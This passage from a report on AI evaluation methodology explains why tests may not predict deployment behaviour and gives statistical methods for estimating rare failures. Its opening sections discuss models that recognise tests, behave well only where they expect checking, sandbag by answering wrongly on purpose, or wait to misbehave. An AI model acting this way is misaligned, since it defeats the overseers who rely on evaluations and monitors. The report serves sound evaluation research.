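Agreement between test and deployment on harmless actions therefore may not extend to harmful ones. If an agent handles 97% of refunds correctly in both the test and real use, the test predicts its handling of refunds well, but an agent waiting for a chance to steal would produce the same results.

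Road tests were an acceptable solution to the equivalent problem for cars because they did almost no harm. They showed how the Volkswagens behaved in real driving and produced only a few extra hours of dirty exhaust. But nobody can responsibly give an untrusted model the means to cause a disaster to see whether it would.

The same problem affects attempts to measure how well a model recognises tests. A developer can build an obvious test and a realistic imitation of deployment, then check whether the model behaves differently in the two. But a capable model could recognise both as tests and behave well in each.

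Some good objections to the argument limit the problem for current models, but they become weaker as models become more capable. A difference between test and deployment matters only if the model notices it, and today's models may miss clues that seem obvious to people. A model that searched for such clues would often have to reason about them, and monitors might detect this in its written reasoning or its activations. Developers could also have people look for clues before the test and remove the ones they find.

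The argument also applies only to behaviour that a model has a reason to hide. A model that invents tool results out of carelessness has no reason to do so only with real users. Comparisons such as those by Williams and colleagues can therefore show how well a test predicts ordinary faults, even if they reveal little about a model that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

### Making tests harder to recognise

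The most direct remedy is to build tests from real inputs. When OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 classed them as tests about as often as it did real traffic. But replay covers only what people did with earlier models, so it leaves out any new capabilities the next model will have. Evaluators also have to simulate or restrict an agent's tools wherever a real action could do damage, and those are the actions they most want to test.

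Old conversations may also contain clues of their own. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that models judged coding sessions with Claude models to be more like real use than sessions with GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained after the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. This shows that traces of the original model remain when the end of a conversation is rewritten, but not that a model can recognise a replay.

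Evaluators can also measure how recognisable a test is and publish the result alongside the score. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute compares test runs with its own staff's use of the coding agent Claude Code. With real tasks as a reference, the institute can separate clues in the task from clues in the environment. Here is an invented example:

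| Task | Environment | Classed as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 5% |
| Real | Artificial | 15% |
| Artificial | Artificial | 60% |

The environment adds 10 percentage points and the task adds 45, so improving the simulated files and tools would not help much. The institute warns that some tasks may always be recognisable as tests, because nobody yet uses AI models for work with such high stakes.

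Measuring recognition depends on the model answering truthfully, since it could hide its ability by deliberately answering wrongly. Reasoning that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one. In a follow-up to its blackmail research, Anthropic mainly selected transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

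Monitoring a model after release avoids the need to imitate deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed reasoning about scoring or oversight in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding work. None of the confirmed cases showed the model recognising that it was in deployment. These figures include only reasoning that the model wrote down and the monitor detected.

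A monitor may detect a harmful action only after the harm has happened. Monitoring can also become another test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model might behave well only where it expects to be checked, and take more risks when working for a customer whose privacy settings limit logging. They also warn that developers turn detected misbehaviour into new tests and then improve the model's scores on them. This can favour models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses.

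## Rare failures and the number of real trials needed

Monitoring after release reveals a rare failure only once it has happened, so developers want to estimate its rate before release. Real trials are expensive, and a few hundred will usually contain no rare failures. Evaluators therefore need to know what they can conclude from trials without failures, and how far simulated trials can make up for a shortage of real ones.

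### What a clean record shows

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. An evaluator who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. After 100 clean trials, the upper limit is about 3%. After 200,000 clean trials, roughly the number of conversations OpenAI replayed for most of its models, the limit is 1.5 per 100,000.

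Drug researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that did not occur in their trials.

The rule also explains why carmakers cannot prove through test driving alone that a self-driving car is safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation based on a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that its car's death rate is no higher. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough.

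AI developers can run a million test conversations far more easily than a carmaker can drive 275 million miles, but their systems may have many millions of conversations a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million test conversations, so testing would probably miss it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures a day.

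The limit of 3 ÷ n is too low if the trials are not independent. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and sees no failures. If every reply has the same independent chance of failing, n is 100,000 and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.003%. If a prompt either always or never causes a failure, the extra replies add no information, so n is 1,000 and the limit is 0.3%.

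The limit is also too low if the grader misses failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they accept a count of zero. For a grader with a known sensitivity, the corrected limit is:

upper limit = 3 ÷ (n × sensitivity)

A grader that catches half of all failures doubles the limit.

A clean record may also be poor evidence that a new model is safer than the last. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much more likely a clean result is at one harm rate than at twice that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the public AdvBench set, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Even 100,000 clean trials are less than twice as likely at the lower rate when the higher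 rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000.

### Correcting a simulation with paired trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but their average may be wrong. Evaluators can correct it by running some of the same trials in reality:

estimate = mean of all simulated results + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Take an invented customer-support agent that succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated conversations. For 20 of them, the company also has the result with a real customer who made the same request:

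| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 15 | 3 |
| Simulated failure | 0 | 2 |

In these 20 pairs, the agent succeeded 90% of the time in simulation and 75% in reality, a drop of 15 percentage points. Subtracting 15 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 65%. This is lower than the real average of 75% because the 20 requests seem to have been easier than usual. The agent did better on them in simulation too. The standard error is about 8 points, compared with 10 for the 20 real results alone.

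The correction can also make the estimate worse. With plenty of simulated trials, it helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. If the real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation ρ must be greater than 0.5 for the correction to help.

A weighted version avoids this problem:

estimate = mean of real results + weight × (mean of all simulated results − mean of simulated results in the pairs)

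A weight of 1 gives almost the same estimate as the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the general result that the best weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². If the real and simulated results vary equally, these numbers of pairs are as informative as 100 real trials:

| ρ | Pairs needed, best weight | Pairs needed, weight of 1 |
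|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 91 | 140 |

The savings in the middle column are a best case. They depend on these assumptions:

- The evaluators have far more simulated trials than pairs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with n pairs and k further simulated trials, the factor is 1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n).
- The pairs and the other simulated trials are independent random samples of the situations in deployment.
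- The evaluators know the best weight. In practice they estimate it from the pairs, which adds some error.
- They want to know an average, such as a success rate, and not how bad the worst cases are.

This ρ compares individual trials of one system, whereas the r in the robot studies compared the average scores of a handful of policies. Having so few policies made r very uncertain. Even a high r does not imply a high ρ, because a simulator can predict each policy's success rate perfectly without predicting which attempts will fail. Measuring ρ precisely also takes many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to tell two correlations apart.

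### Trials saved with a robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction with a weight of 1, using a method called SureSim. A robot arm had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. The team scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object. They made digital copies of about 120 real objects and added other digital objects from an existing collection. Each estimate used 60 pairs.

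| Policy | ρ | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to move a tomato | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the first row, the method saved fewer trials than one might expect. The differences vary about half as much as the real scores, which suggests a saving of about half. The saving was probably smaller because SureSim's confidence intervals allow for the full range of possible values, which is −1 to 1 for a difference but only 0 to 1 for a real score. In return, the intervals are valid for any number of trials.

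The last row shows that the gain can vanish even when the simulator gets the average nearly right. With the three easier positions, π0 averaged 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation. The real scores hardly varied, so there was little variation for the simulation to predict, and subtracting its results only added noise.

More simulation cannot fix this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same kind of correction for delicate robot tasks, notes that as simulated trials are added, the interval stops shrinking at a width set by the variance of the differences.

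The additional digital objects may also have differed from the real ones. With four starting positions, π0 scored 0.82 on the digital copies of the real objects but 0.77 on the additional objects. If the additional objects were harder to pick up, the corrected estimate would be about 0.05 too low for the real ones, and more simulated trials would not reveal the error.

### Trials saved in driving and walking

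Luo and colleagues used the weighted version. In one experiment, they reconstructed recorded drives in a simulator and compared how close the car came to other vehicles in simulation and in reality. At intersections, they had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 additional simulated drives. Using the simulated drives cut the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives to get an equally precise estimate.

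The correlation was 0.995, perhaps partly because the simulator rebuilt each scene from the real drive. With a correlation that high, the number of simulated drives limited the gain. With k = 781, k ÷ (k + n) is 0.85, so even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by only 85%.

They also used open-loop simulation, in which the other road users follow fixed paths, to predict results from the more resource-intensive closed-loop simulation. In one type of traffic scene, the correlation between the two was 0.79, and 350 pairs of open-loop and closed-loop runs were as informative as 715 closed-loop runs alone. AI evaluators might similarly use many single-reply tests to reduce the number of full conversations they need.

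Luo and colleagues measured how far a four-legged robot's speed was from the commanded speed in 200 real tests and matching simulations. The correlation between the real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3%. They then used some of the pairs to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. With 50 training pairs, the correlation rose to 0.62.

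They report that matching the improved estimate without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training. The variance fell by only about 6%, and about 13 more real tests would have reduced it as much.

Badithela and colleagues warn that confidence intervals from the weighted method can be too narrow when there are few pairs. In their comparison of two simulators, the intervals could become less reliable with more simulated trials. A developer who needs a dependable limit but has only a few dozen pairs may therefore prefer another method, even if it saves fewer real trials.

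### Extrapolating to rare outputs

Evaluators can often study a language model's rare failures in another way, by calculating or estimating how likely it is to give a harmful reply even if it has never given one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for each query in a test set, then uses the highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set.

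They convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For the most dangerous queries, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The team fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. In this invented example, −ln p falls by a third with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of a harmful reply |
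|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method's average error was 2.4 powers of ten.

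Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole replies and looked for a telltale keyword, and the average error was a factor of only about 1.5. All the forecasts assume that test queries come from the same source as deployment queries. This was true in the experiments because a Claude model wrote both sets.

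Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a given query with a method called importance sampling. They change the model's activations to make harmful replies common, sample from this unsafe version and correct for the change:

estimate = average of (reply's probability in the original ÷ its probability in the unsafe version), with harmless replies counted as 0

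Suppose the unsafe version gives 200 harmful replies out of 500, and each of them is 4,000 times less likely in the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 200 ÷ 4,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly 500 times would probably have produced no harmful replies.

The team tested five open models on 313 harmful requests and compared the estimates with counts of harmful replies among 10,000 ordinarily sampled replies per request. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling for about the same accuracy. But the comparison left out requests with no harmful reply among the 10,000, so it could not check the lowest estimates.

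The ordinary replies also showed that trying each request only once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them over 10,000 replies per request.

Wording mattered even more. For one request, the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. To predict a rate in deployment, a developer therefore also has to know how users word their requests:

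deployment rate = sum over all queries of (share of use × probability of failure)

Angell and colleagues estimate only the second factor. They predicted the worst case among new queries fairly well, but they split the rewordings at random, so both sets probably contained versions of the same requests. Their method also requires access to the model's internal parameters and a reliable grader, and they studied only single replies.

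*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) describes a method for estimating the rates of failures that extra training has made rare. One model had been trained to compare passwords and similar secrets without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Both this model and the version without the extra training typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts. The upper limit on the failure rate was therefore 0.15% for both, so it was impossible to tell from these attempts whether the training had helped.

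ALE reverses the effect of the training, step by step, until the failure is common. It measures the failure rate at that point and uses the probabilities of the failed replies to calculate how fast the rate falls as the training takes effect again. For 37 of 41 rates, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured value. The method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 and used up to about 1,000 graded replies, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

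Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling estimates could be far off when a failure took several forms, because the altered model did not always produce all of them. A team looking for leaks of customer data might likewise amplify one kind of leak and miss another.

These methods greatly reduce the number of test replies a developer needs, but they do not compare the test with deployment.

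### When no real failure has occurred

Paired trials compare a test with reality, but the method needs some failures in the real trials. Suppose a company's support agent reveals another customer's data in 0.2% of 100,000 simulated conversations. In 1,000 pairs, it does so three times in simulation and never in reality. The first formula gives a real failure rate of 0.2% − 0.3%, or −0.1%, which is impossible. The company can't calculate ρ either, because that requires dividing by the standard deviation of the real results, which is zero. It can conclude only that the real rate is probably below 0.3%, which it could have concluded from the real conversations alone.

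A ρ of 0.9 for correct refunds in the same conversations would not help with leaks, because leaks may depend on something else, such as fraudsters who pretend to be another customer. If the simulated customers never do this, the simulation can be useless for predicting leaks even if it predicts refunds very well.

Waiting for enough real failures is slow. At a leak rate of 1 in 100,000, the company would need about a million real conversations to see ten leaks. By then it would know the rate to within about a third without any simulation. The measured ρ could still be useful for the next agent, but only if ρ stayed about the same.

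Even a perfect simulator would save few real trials in such a case. Suppose all leaks come from 1% of conversations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak, so the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. A simulator that gave the exact probability for every conversation would have a ρ² of only about 0.001, because luck mostly determines which of the risky conversations lead to a leak. Pairing would save about one real trial in a thousand. A low ρ for rare failures therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is bad.

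The company can learn more by counting a more common event that precedes the failure, much as Luo and colleagues measured the distance to other vehicles instead of waiting for collisions. For example, an agent might open the wrong customer's record in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, or about 100 times in 100,000 real conversations. The company could then start simulated conversations from the moment the wrong record is opened and count how often the agent reveals what it has read. If it does so 1% of the time, the estimated leak rate is 1 in 100,000 conversations. The rate of opening wrong records would come from real data, but the 1% would come only from simulation, and the estimate would miss any leak that happens in another way.
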